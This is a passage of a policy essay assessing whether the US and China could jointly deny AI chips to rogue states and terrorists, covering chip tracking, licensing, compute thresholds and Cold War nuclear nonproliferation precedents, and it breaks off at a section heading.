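The signed reply can be trusted only if the key is secure. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it elsewhere. They propose identifying each GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) by small differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but they haven't shown that the method works across a large fleet.

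A chip also has to be powered on and connected to the internet to respond, so the method can't track chips through a port or warehouse, or locate a smuggled chip that is kept offline. A missing response is still useful, but only if the rules require owners to keep their chips responding.

Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they used servers from Google's cloud service, so a network of landmark servers might not need new machines. If it did, 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald expect the required change to the chips' built-in software to cost less than $1 million.

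Estimates of the time needed have varied more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method highly feasible, though imprecise, and estimated that it would take two to four years. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's trade association called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who sponsored those rules said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

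Nvidia has since done much of this voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove where their chips are, but it gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the computing power of the largest known datacentre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

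A location check accurate to within twenty miles can usually show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It is much less help against terrorists, who may work in a country where the chips are legal, because it doesn't show who is using them.

### Chips that need permission

Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore add controls that can disable a chip. Under periodic licensing, a chip keeps working only if it regularly receives a new digital signature from an authority, which could refuse to sign for a chip that had crossed a border or shown signs of tampering. They compare this to an owner disabling a stolen iPhone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which a separate processor on the chip checks for the signed certificate.

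This would make a smuggled chip stop working when its licence ran out, even if it never went online. A thief could keep using it only by forging the signature, altering the software that checks for it or tampering with the hardware. Today's chips may not be secure enough to prevent these attacks, so new ones might be necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100 appears to have some protection against a user loading older, less secure software, but that this protection is probably too weak to rely on.

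Customers may object more strongly to licensing than to location checks. Nvidia says that its chips contain no "kill switches" and that adding them would be a mistake. Transformer points out that a location check doesn't need a kill switch. But a licence that can expire is very close to one, and a foreign government may not want its hospitals and banks to depend on Washington's approval.

Another control limits how chips link up. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a chip that connects only to others on an approved list is of little use in an illicit cluster. Governments could sell such chips to countries they wouldn't trust with ordinary ones. But developers are getting better at training models across scattered sites with slow connections, and they publish their methods. Limits on linking also do little about models that need only a few chips.

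Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. They don't claim the controls are perfect, but they expect protection to improve as owners replace old hardware. That could happen quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that rate held and every chip sold from now on had these controls, then after one year chips without them would account for about 40% of all the computing power ever sold, and after two years about 16%. Even 16% would be an enormous amount for a rogue actor to draw on, so the value of the controls depends on how much computing power a rogue actor needs.

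### Training, adapting and running a model

*The Closing Window* puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the chips alone would cost roughly $300 million to $3 billion, far more than any ordinary terrorist group could afford. A small state could afford 10,000 chips if it could get them, and Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments can be that large.

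Less capable models take less computing power to train. Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. If an H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed, a thousand of them would need about four months to repeat that training, and sixteen would need almost twenty years. This makes their draft treaty's limit of sixteen unmonitored chips reasonable, at least for training.

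Adapting an existing model is far cheaper. Developers estimate the work as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers in the model) that are active for each word fragment and D is the number of fragments in the training text. For an illustrative model with 30 billion active parameters and 100 million fragments of specialist text, this comes to

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^19 operations,

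or less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the work that went into R1. Sixteen H100s could do it in under an hour at the same speed. Adapting a very large model can also take a lot of memory, but some methods train a small add-on and leave the rest alone, which keeps the requirement close to that for running it.

Memory is the main constraint on running a model. According to *The Closing Window*, the parameters of the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about 1 terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen can store such a model and sixteen leave some memory for running it. The treaty would therefore leave unmonitored about as many chips as a group needs to run one of the best open models.

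Smaller models need even less computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. No government is going to license every computer that has one of these cards.

*The Closing Window* concludes that governments must stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because they would otherwise have to watch even small clusters. The 2025 strategy doesn't do this, because it lets the great powers keep building more capable models.

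Denial can still limit the scale of what a rogue group does with AI. A group with sixteen chips can run one or a few copies of a large model, but a hacking campaign against thousands of targets might need far more copies. Models also do better on many problems when they can work longer, which takes more computing power. Chip controls are therefore more useful against a group that needs models to do a lot of work than against one that wants some expert advice.

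### A falling threshold

All these requirements are shrinking. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $59 in two years ($10,000 ÷ 13²).

The price of an AI capability falls fastest when the capability is new. The decline starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge extra only until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower average of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would cut the price of a $10,000 task to between $100 and $400 in two years. Even this slower decline would greatly increase what a small group can afford.

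These figures are for the cost of running models, including the seller's profit or loss. Better hardware explains only a little of the fall, since AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year. Most of the rest must come from more efficient models and lower margins. Both help a group that rents, but only more efficient models reduce the number of chips a group needs to own.

For training, the closest equivalent is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10-fold but calls its method quite unreliable. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly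 later developers can match an ability that someone else has already reached.

The table shows how this uncertainty affects denial. It gives the time from when developers first train a dangerous model, using either 10,000 or 100,000 chips, until sixteen chips of the same kind could train one equally fast.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time if the first model took 10,000 chips | Time if the first model took 100,000 chips |
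|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 50-fold | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

Small groups may not benefit from all of this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. In a comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A group with sixteen chips may not get the improvements a company gets with 100,000, so the true delay may be longer than the table shows.

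On the other hand, a latecomer can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training a new model on the stronger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took only 3% of the computing power used to train the original. This is one reason to expect imitation to take far fewer resources than invention. Chip controls alone can't prevent a rogue actor from doing something similar with any strong model it can download or query.

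### Routes that need no smuggled chips

A terrorist group may never need to train a model, because the easiest option is to download an open-weight one. The developer can't recall it, and anyone with a copy can train away its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely to use it to make them.

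A group that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them through the cloud. Renting also allows some control, because the chips stay in a large datacentre and their owner can cut a customer off. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting small buyers' chip purchases and steering those buyers towards the cloud. Cloud companies would then have to know who their customers were and notice suspicious use. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power providers supply and to whom, and rate such audits as moderately effective.

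The United States has begun to regulate rented chips, mainly with China in mind. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced controls on remote access to "super intelligence" chips, the US government's current term for AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in datacentres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Iran and North Korea are under such embargoes, so the rule should make large rentals harder for them. It does little to stop a terrorist from renting a few chips through a front company in Europe.

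Rogue actors could also steal model weights, which the second layer of the strategy, information security, is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to limit access to the weights to staff who need it, watch for disloyal employees and submit to government tests of their defences. A thief who gets past these defences has to copy only about a terabyte, and *The Closing Window* points out that nobody knows how to prove afterwards that every copy has been deleted.

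Security that can keep out terrorists but not superpowers might not stop a small pariah state with good hackers. North Korea would have trouble hiding 10,000 chips, but it might be able to steal a model trained elsewhere. Weak security at an American laboratory could therefore undo much of what chip controls achieve against such a state.

A rogue actor's simplest route is to open an account with an AI company and ask for help. The third layer, safeguards on models, is meant to deal with this. Hendrycks and colleagues regard training a model to refuse dangerous requests as a manageable technical problem. They think it is harder to give every company a reason to prevent misuse, to check customers' identities and to get countries to coordinate, since a determined user refused by one service can try a laxer one.

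These three layers support each other. Safeguards work only while the company controls the model, so it has to keep the weights secret. Chip controls make it harder for a group to build a substitute. But all three layers are weaker if a law-abiding company publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the only defense left is to deny them the few chips they need to run the model.

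### Whom compute denial holds back

Compute denial is most effective against a small state that wants to train its own dangerous model. Such a state would at first need thousands of chips, and inspectors are reasonably good at finding that many. If training requirements fall at Epoch AI's central rate, sixteen chips would be enough three or four years after the first such model, though the delay could be under two years or over ten. The wait would be shorter for a state that could quietly gather a few hundred chips or get them from a patron.

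Chip controls would hinder terrorists much less. Most terrorist groups lack the money and engineers to train a frontier model, so denying them 10,000 chips changes little. They are more likely to use a model that somebody else has trained. No register will reliably keep sixteen chips from a well-funded group, let alone a gaming computer from an ordinary one. If open models that run on consumer cards stay about a year behind the frontier, a terrorist group will be able to use a new capability about a year after it first appears, or sooner if it can rent or buy a small cluster to run a larger open model.

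This is a problem for the 2025 strategy, which relies on denial because threats don't work on terrorists. Chip controls mainly constrain small states, whose rulers might respond to threats anyway. Stopping terrorists depends much more on whether AI companies guard their models, monitor their users and decline to publish anything too dangerous. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, a government will need its rival's help with those companies at least as much as with the chips.

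## How did Washington and Moscow deter each other while denying the bomb to others?

Any such help would have to come from a hostile government. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is realistic because rivals have done it before. They write that during the Cold War the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on nuclear, biological and chemical arms "not from altruism but from self-preservation". Nuclear weapons are the main test of this claim, and the first attempt to control them jointly failed.

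### The offer of 1946

In June 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mine to the reactor. Its inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no great power would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

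Moscow objected to the order of the steps because it would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its secret bomb programme while the Americans still had a stockpile. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that governments first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. That December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not control Soviet uranium without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 Soviet scientists tested their own bomb.

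Baruch had asked Moscow to freeze a race it was losing. Salib's point that China won't accept permanent second place also applies to Moscow in 1946. Hendrycks and colleagues see a resemblance to the Baruch Plan in proposals for an international consortium to lead AI development, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. They treat the idea as a form of monopoly. Washington and Moscow began to cooperate on denying the bomb to others only after both had it.

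### Moscow helps China, then stops

Before that, Moscow helped its ally China towards the bomb. Mao Zedong ordered a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), the Soviet Union helped plan a plutonium plant and promised China a sample bomb. The agreement began to break down in June 1959. When the aid ended, Moscow had not delivered the bomb or any of the plant's key components.

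China already had enough to carry on without Soviet aid. An institute near Beijing, which had a Soviet research reactor, produced ten tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, for a plant at Lanzhou. In October 1964 China exploded a uranium bomb. The end of Soviet aid may well have slowed the programme, but it came too late to stop it. Moscow acted alone after falling out with its ally, and Washington learned of the break from the CIA, so this was not joint denial.

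### Washington asks for help against China

President John F. Kennedy hoped the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China would lead Moscow to work with Washington against a Chinese bomb. He raised China's nuclear ambitions with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban treaty was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, suggested a bargain in which the two superpowers would keep the bomb from both Germany and China. Together they could threaten to destroy China's nuclear facilities if it refused to stop.

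That spring the American military chiefs listed ways to coerce Beijing, ranging from propaganda, sabotage and blockade to air strikes and even a tactical nuclear weapon. They called overt force unrealistic for the United States alone, because China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. They thought Soviet cooperation could prevent escalation and lead China to give in quickly on the issue.

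In May, Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to talk privately about China. Dobrynin wanted to talk about Germany instead. Washington was planning a multilateral force (MLF), a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles under NATO control, which would give West Germany and other allies a say in using them. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then wrote a paper on steps to stop China's nuclear programme, starting with Soviet persuasion and ending with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He assumed that Moscow would want Washington to drop or change the MLF in return. Kennedy was willing to consider it, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were already too deeply involved.

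Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban and told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss either. He said he couldn't isolate Beijing while France also rejected the test ban. He also argued that countries without the bomb shouted loudest, so having one would make China more restrained. Chinese envoys had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, but Khrushchev could hardly plan an attack on a fellow communist state with the Americans. Harriman secured the Limited Test Ban Treaty but no agreement on China.

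Historians disagree about how far Kennedy meant to go. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as just talk, and some scholars think Kennedy had no particular action in mind when he wrote to Harriman. But Burr and Richelson found evidence of more than talk. On 31 July 1963 the Pentagon ordered a contingency plan for a conventional attack on China's nuclear sites, and in September American officials discussed commando raids with Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland wouldn't be shot down.

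Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the episode is a weak argument for preventive sabotage. American analysts mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and were startled when China's first bomb used uranium, so an air strike might have hit the wrong part of the programme. By late 1963 a State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't pose a major threat to American interests, and that acting without Moscow would do serious political damage. President Lyndon Johnson, who was campaigning for election, let the test go ahead.

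### Moscow sounds out Washington

Six years later, in March 1969, Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about fifty men. The two armies clashed repeatedly over the following months. This time the Soviets approached the Americans. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Burr (2001) published the American record of the meeting in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*. Other Soviet officials made similar remarks. A general stationed in Tehran told an American that Moscow wouldn't hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with large forces.

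The State Department called Davydov's question a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet strike below 50%. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, noting that the Soviets wouldn't ask such a question lightly. One of his staff thought that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would not be a disaster for the United States and might even solve the problem of China's bomb. Outside experts advised the government to avoid appearing to collude with Moscow, because an attack could strengthen Mao and destabilise Asia and Europe. A senior State Department official soon made the point about collusion in a public speech.

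Nixon was already trying to reach Beijing through Pakistan and Romania, and China's fear of the Soviet Union gave him an opening. Moscow's quarrel with China gave Washington a reason to seek better relations with Beijing rather than join the Soviets against the Chinese bomb.

The Soviet soundings may also have been meant to frighten Beijing, and Burr leaves open whether they reflected a real plan. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), news of them convinced Chinese leaders that the danger was real. The leaders put their nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in China's history, left the capital, and in October agreed to talks about the border. If the soundings were a threat, they partly worked, but China kept its bomb. In June, State Department specialists had doubted that Moscow would strike, because no attack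 could remove the Chinese threat permanently. Wildeford and Delaney make much the same objection to bombing a datacentre.

These are the closest Cold War parallels to a MAIM attack, since both concerned destroying a weapons programme before it matured. In both cases, the government considering force wanted to know where the other superpower stood and got no encouragement.

### The treaty and the German question

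While efforts to use force stalled, diplomats made progress on a treaty. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 countries with nuclear weapons. In April his government showed Moscow a three-article draft of a nonproliferation treaty. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces the negotiations that followed, in which the hardest question was what counted as giving others the bomb.

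The United States already kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Western Europe under the custody of American personnel, but allied forces could use some of them in a war if the president released them. Washington wanted a treaty that would preserve this arrangement and leave room for the MLF. Dobrynin feared that the MLF would let West Germany acquire the bomb gradually. At first the force could fire only if every member agreed, but the members might later switch to majority voting, which would end the American veto.

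The rival drafts of 1965 reflect this dispute. The American draft prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state without them, so a NATO force would still be legal as long as Washington kept its veto. The Soviet draft denied such states any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. That would have ruled out the MLF, and American officials worried that it would also rule out NATO's existing arrangements. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council thought Moscow might tolerate those arrangements if Washington gave up the MLF.

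They made roughly this trade over the next year. In January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to Johnson that West Germany obviously aimed to possess nuclear weapons. Johnson replied that proliferation occurred when a country without nuclear weapons acquired its own, or gained the right to fire them without the explicit agreement of an existing nuclear power. He then steered his allies away from a shared missile fleet, which officials called the "hardware" solution, and towards shared planning and consultation, or "software". An American government history published by the National Security Archive dates the thaw to talks in Geneva in August 1966, when the American side gave up on the hardware solution. In September the negotiators spent a week at the Waldorf Astoria in New York and agreed on language for the treaty. According to Alberque, the Soviet Union stopped trying to use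 the treaty to weaken NATO and got guarantees that West Germany wouldn't control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

The negotiators also had to decide who would check compliance. The Soviet side suggested leaving this to each country's intelligence agencies. Rusk answered that this would suit only Moscow. He said that about 97% of what the Soviets wanted to know about the United States was public, another 2% came from officials who talked too much, and Soviet spies collected the rest. Washington had no comparable access to information about the Soviet Union. Arnold sees a similar imbalance between American and Chinese AI companies today. The treaty avoided this problem by requiring inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so neither superpower had to open its own weapons programme to the other.

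On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet chairmen of the disarmament conference in Geneva submitted identical drafts of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), with the article on inspections left blank. A State Department history explains that the two sides couldn't agree on how the IAEA would work with Euratom, the body that already inspected nuclear plants in much of Western Europe. They added the missing article in January 1968 and presented a joint draft in March. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

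Article I applies to the nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty defines as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They may not transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. They also may not assist, encourage or induce a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons may not accept them or control over them, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek or receive help in making them.

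Washington told its allies that existing NATO arrangements were compatible with the treaty because it would not transfer weapons or control of them unless there was a war, when the treaty would no longer apply. Moscow tolerated that interpretation for decades. In 2015 a Russian diplomat told a treaty conference that NATO's arrangements violated both articles, although Alberque shows that the two superpowers had written the articles to accommodate those arrangements.

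Many governments disliked the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A document from the National Security Archive attributes West Germany's objections to its reluctance to give up access to nuclear power for ever while it saw no progress towards reunification. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty and Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option. American officials also saw a loophole that would let a country legally come close to having a bomb, a stage they called "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build one. India never signed, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

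The two countries cooperated in this way without being friends or disarming. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, the year they submitted identical treaty drafts, and the Soviet stockpile was growing fast. Soviet missiles were shooting down American aircraft over North Vietnam. On the day the treaty was signed, Johnson announced that the superpowers would discuss limits on their own missiles, but Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and Washington put the talks off. The nonproliferation treaty survived the invasion, though the US Senate didn't approve it until March 1969.

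The missile talks began in 1969 and led to the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this treaty as a model for agreeing not to fortify datacentres. It is a fair example of rivals choosing to stay vulnerable to each other. But the superpowers had agreed four years earlier to deny the bomb to others, so they didn't have to settle the rules of their own standoff before cooperating against third parties.

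### The Kalahari test site

The most striking case of cooperation came in August 1977, when South Africa's apartheid government was preparing an underground nuclear test. It had drilled two shafts in the Kalahari Desert, each about 750 feet deep. A Soviet satellite had passed over the site on 3 and 4 July. According to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, Moscow probably knew where to look because it had a spy in the South African navy.

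Bidgood and Potter's *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* dates the Soviet warning to 6 August. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) describes the message, in which Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Jimmy Carter about the site and asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear power from emerging. Two days later, Brezhnev also wrote to the British prime minister. By sharing this information, Moscow risked exposing its spy, because the Americans might wonder why a Soviet satellite was studying that part of the desert.

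Washington's first response, drafted on 10 August, asked for the site's coordinates, size, layout and exact nature (Christopher 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). An American satellite had already photographed the site on 4 July, but Bidgood and Potter couldn't establish when analysts first studied the pictures or why. Within days of Brezhnev's message, American intelligence had confirmed that the site had many of the features of a nuclear test facility. The Soviet message may therefore have contributed urgency more than information, since Carter could hardly ignore the matter once Moscow had raised it.

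On 13 August Philip Farley, a State Department official, recommended in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (Farley, 1977) that the United States immediately warn South Africa and then demand to inspect the site. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Farley wanted France to join in because it was the main supplier of equipment for South Africa's nuclear power programme. Washington would also make sure that Israel didn't side with South Africa, and would ask Moscow to do nothing for a week that might interfere.

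If inspectors found a test site, Farley wanted South Africa to dismantle it, open all its nuclear plants to international inspection and move towards joining the NPT. The White House settled for less. *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) quotes documents in which Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, rejected dismantlement as "too much to ask". Carter mainly wanted to stop the test, and wrote that the South Africans could lie about their plans if it helped them save face.

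South Africa promised not to test, and Carter announced its assurances on 23 August. The day before, Brzezinski had sent him an intelligence assessment that explains why he didn't press South Africa for the truth about its weapons programme. *Assessment of South African Intentions to Test a Nuclear Device* (Brzezinski, 1977) reported that the agencies expected South Africa to continue the programme and eventually test a bomb, but saw nothing that would make it hurry, so the White House knew it was only delaying a test.

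South Africa stopped its test preparations in the Kalahari but went on to build six bombs. It then dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and admitted in 1993 that it had built them. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion, but the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) notes that no conclusive evidence tied it to South Africa, Israel or anyone else.

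Bidgood and Potter call the joint effort successful, while acknowledging that South Africa got the bomb anyway. The effort did stop the test, but a test is the most visible step in a weapons programme, and South Africa gave it up while keeping the parts that satellites couldn't see. If two governments caught a rogue actor assembling a large AI datacentre, they might similarly stop the construction while the project continued on a smaller scale and better hidden.

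The case also shows how rivals can divide the work. Moscow raised the alarm, and Washington and Paris applied the pressure because they sold South Africa nuclear equipment and could stop. The Soviet press accused the West of helping South Africa develop the bomb, but in private the Americans found Soviet officials cooperative, and their ambassador at the United Nations thought Gromyko's public remarks were "careful and moderate". The two governments cooperated while their allies and clients were fighting in the Horn of Africa.

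### Regular meetings in a bad decade

Washington was already inclined to take the Kalahari warning seriously because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Bidgood and Potter think the Indian test taught Washington what Moscow had already learned from helping China, that peaceful nuclear assistance could help a country build a bomb. Afterwards the superpowers worked together more routinely, including in a new group of nuclear suppliers, where Moscow sided with Washington more often than some of Washington's allies did.

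For much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior American and Soviet officials met every six months to discuss nonproliferation. These consultations survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, though relations on most other subjects were much worse. Carter responded to the invasion by cutting grain sales, boycotting the Moscow Olympics and asking the Senate to shelve a treaty limiting the superpowers' missiles. In late 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, but the two governments kept discussing how to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

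Personal ties seem to have helped. In the 1960s Roland Timerbaev and George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT for Moscow and Washington, agreed on the scope of inspections during a hike by Lake Geneva. Timerbaev was still working on the treaty at its 1985 review conference. Such officials knew one another well, and some of their work was too technical to attract much attention. They spent two years drafting a joint treaty against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but it was never adopted.

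Regular meetings don't prove that the two sides achieved much. Washington knew about Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s but continued to support the country, which was helping the Afghan resistance. Cases of cooperation may also be easier to find than cases in which one side asked for help and got no reply. *Once and Future Partners* (Potter and Bidgood, 2018) studies seven examples of joint work, so it can show that cooperation was possible but not how often it failed.

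Joint action was also not the main thing that kept countries from getting the bomb. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) describes a broad American effort to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, which included alliances, security guarantees and sanctions as well as treaties. Washington applied these measures to both friends and enemies. West Germany, for example, could have lost American protection if it had sought the bomb, and Moscow could not have replaced that protection. Each superpower was most useful in preventing proliferation where it had its own influence.

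### Terrorists came later

The purpose of the Nonproliferation Treaty was to stop more governments from getting the bomb, although Hendrycks and colleagues write that it united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands. The State Department's history has a chapter on "problem countries", which include West Germany, India, Israel, Italy and Japan. Several were American allies, and none was a pariah state. The negotiators had to persuade capable, respectable governments to give up a weapon they could have built.

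Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to give a bomb to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorist groups as well as states. But the treaty's ban on helping others to build a bomb covers only help to states, and it has no rules for guarding material against thieves. IAEA inspectors check whether a government has diverted its own uranium or plutonium to weapons. The first treaty devoted to protecting nuclear material from theft opened for signature only in 1980, and it dealt mainly with material in international transport.

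Security Council Resolution 1540 is a better precedent for denying AI to terrorists. The Council, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted it unanimously in April 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The resolution forbids all states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to pass and enforce laws against such efforts, account for and guard sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports.

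The resolution shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on a binding rule against terrorists. The agreement was fairly easy, though, because each government enforces the rule at home. A committee reviews countries' reports but has no inspectors. The equivalent for AI chips would be the least demanding kind of joint denial, in which the United States and China each track their own chips. The resolution also passed when the three powers were on much better terms than Washington and Moscow had been in 1967, so it is weak evidence of what bitter rivals would accept.

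Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who proposed it, as an example of adversaries finding common ground. Congress approved the first funds in November 1991, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help destroy and secure Soviet weapons. The programme later expanded to much other work, including better protection for stores of nuclear material.

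This did a great deal of good, but it happened when the rivalry had eased. Moscow was short of money and losing control of its territory, and it needed American help to look after its arsenal. The cooperation shrank as the rivalry returned. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most joint work on guarding its nuclear material at the end of 2014. China is neither bankrupt nor falling apart, so it would have no comparable reason to let Americans into its datacentres.

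China's nuclear history also complicates the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues mention American cooperation with China alongside cooperation with the Soviet Union, but for much of the Cold War China was a target of nuclear denial. It protested bitterly when Moscow joined nonproliferation talks in the early 1960s, and each superpower in turn considered bombing its nuclear sites. Chinese officials who remember this may want to know which other states an American scheme to keep a powerful technology from dangerous states would target before they join it.

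### What the precedent is worth

Even with these corrections, Hendrycks and colleagues' central historical claim holds up. Two governments that were ready to destroy each other cooperated for decades to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, including during the Vietnam War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Hostility alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss joint denial of AI chips.

The methods are also worth copying. Washington and Moscow wrote common rules, warned each other of danger and put pressure on the countries that each could influence. They did this without inspecting each other's arsenals, which is encouraging for governments that don't want foreign inspectors in their datacentres. However, their deterrence differed from MAIM, because both had large arsenals by the time they began to cooperate on nonproliferation, and neither made the survival of its rival's weapons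 programme depend on the rival's good behaviour.

They also had more time than Washington and Beijing are likely to have with AI. Twenty-two years passed between Baruch's speech and the signing of the NPT, and by then five countries had the bomb. The two sides took five years to finish the treaty after Washington showed Moscow its three-article draft. At Epoch AI's central rate, chip controls might hold back a small state for only three or four years.

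## When do rivals have reason to deny a weapon to others together, and do AI chips fit?

Scholars agree that Washington and Moscow worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about why. If the motive was specific to nuclear weapons or to the 1960s, it gives Washington and Beijing no reason to do the same with AI chips.

### Why the superpowers colluded

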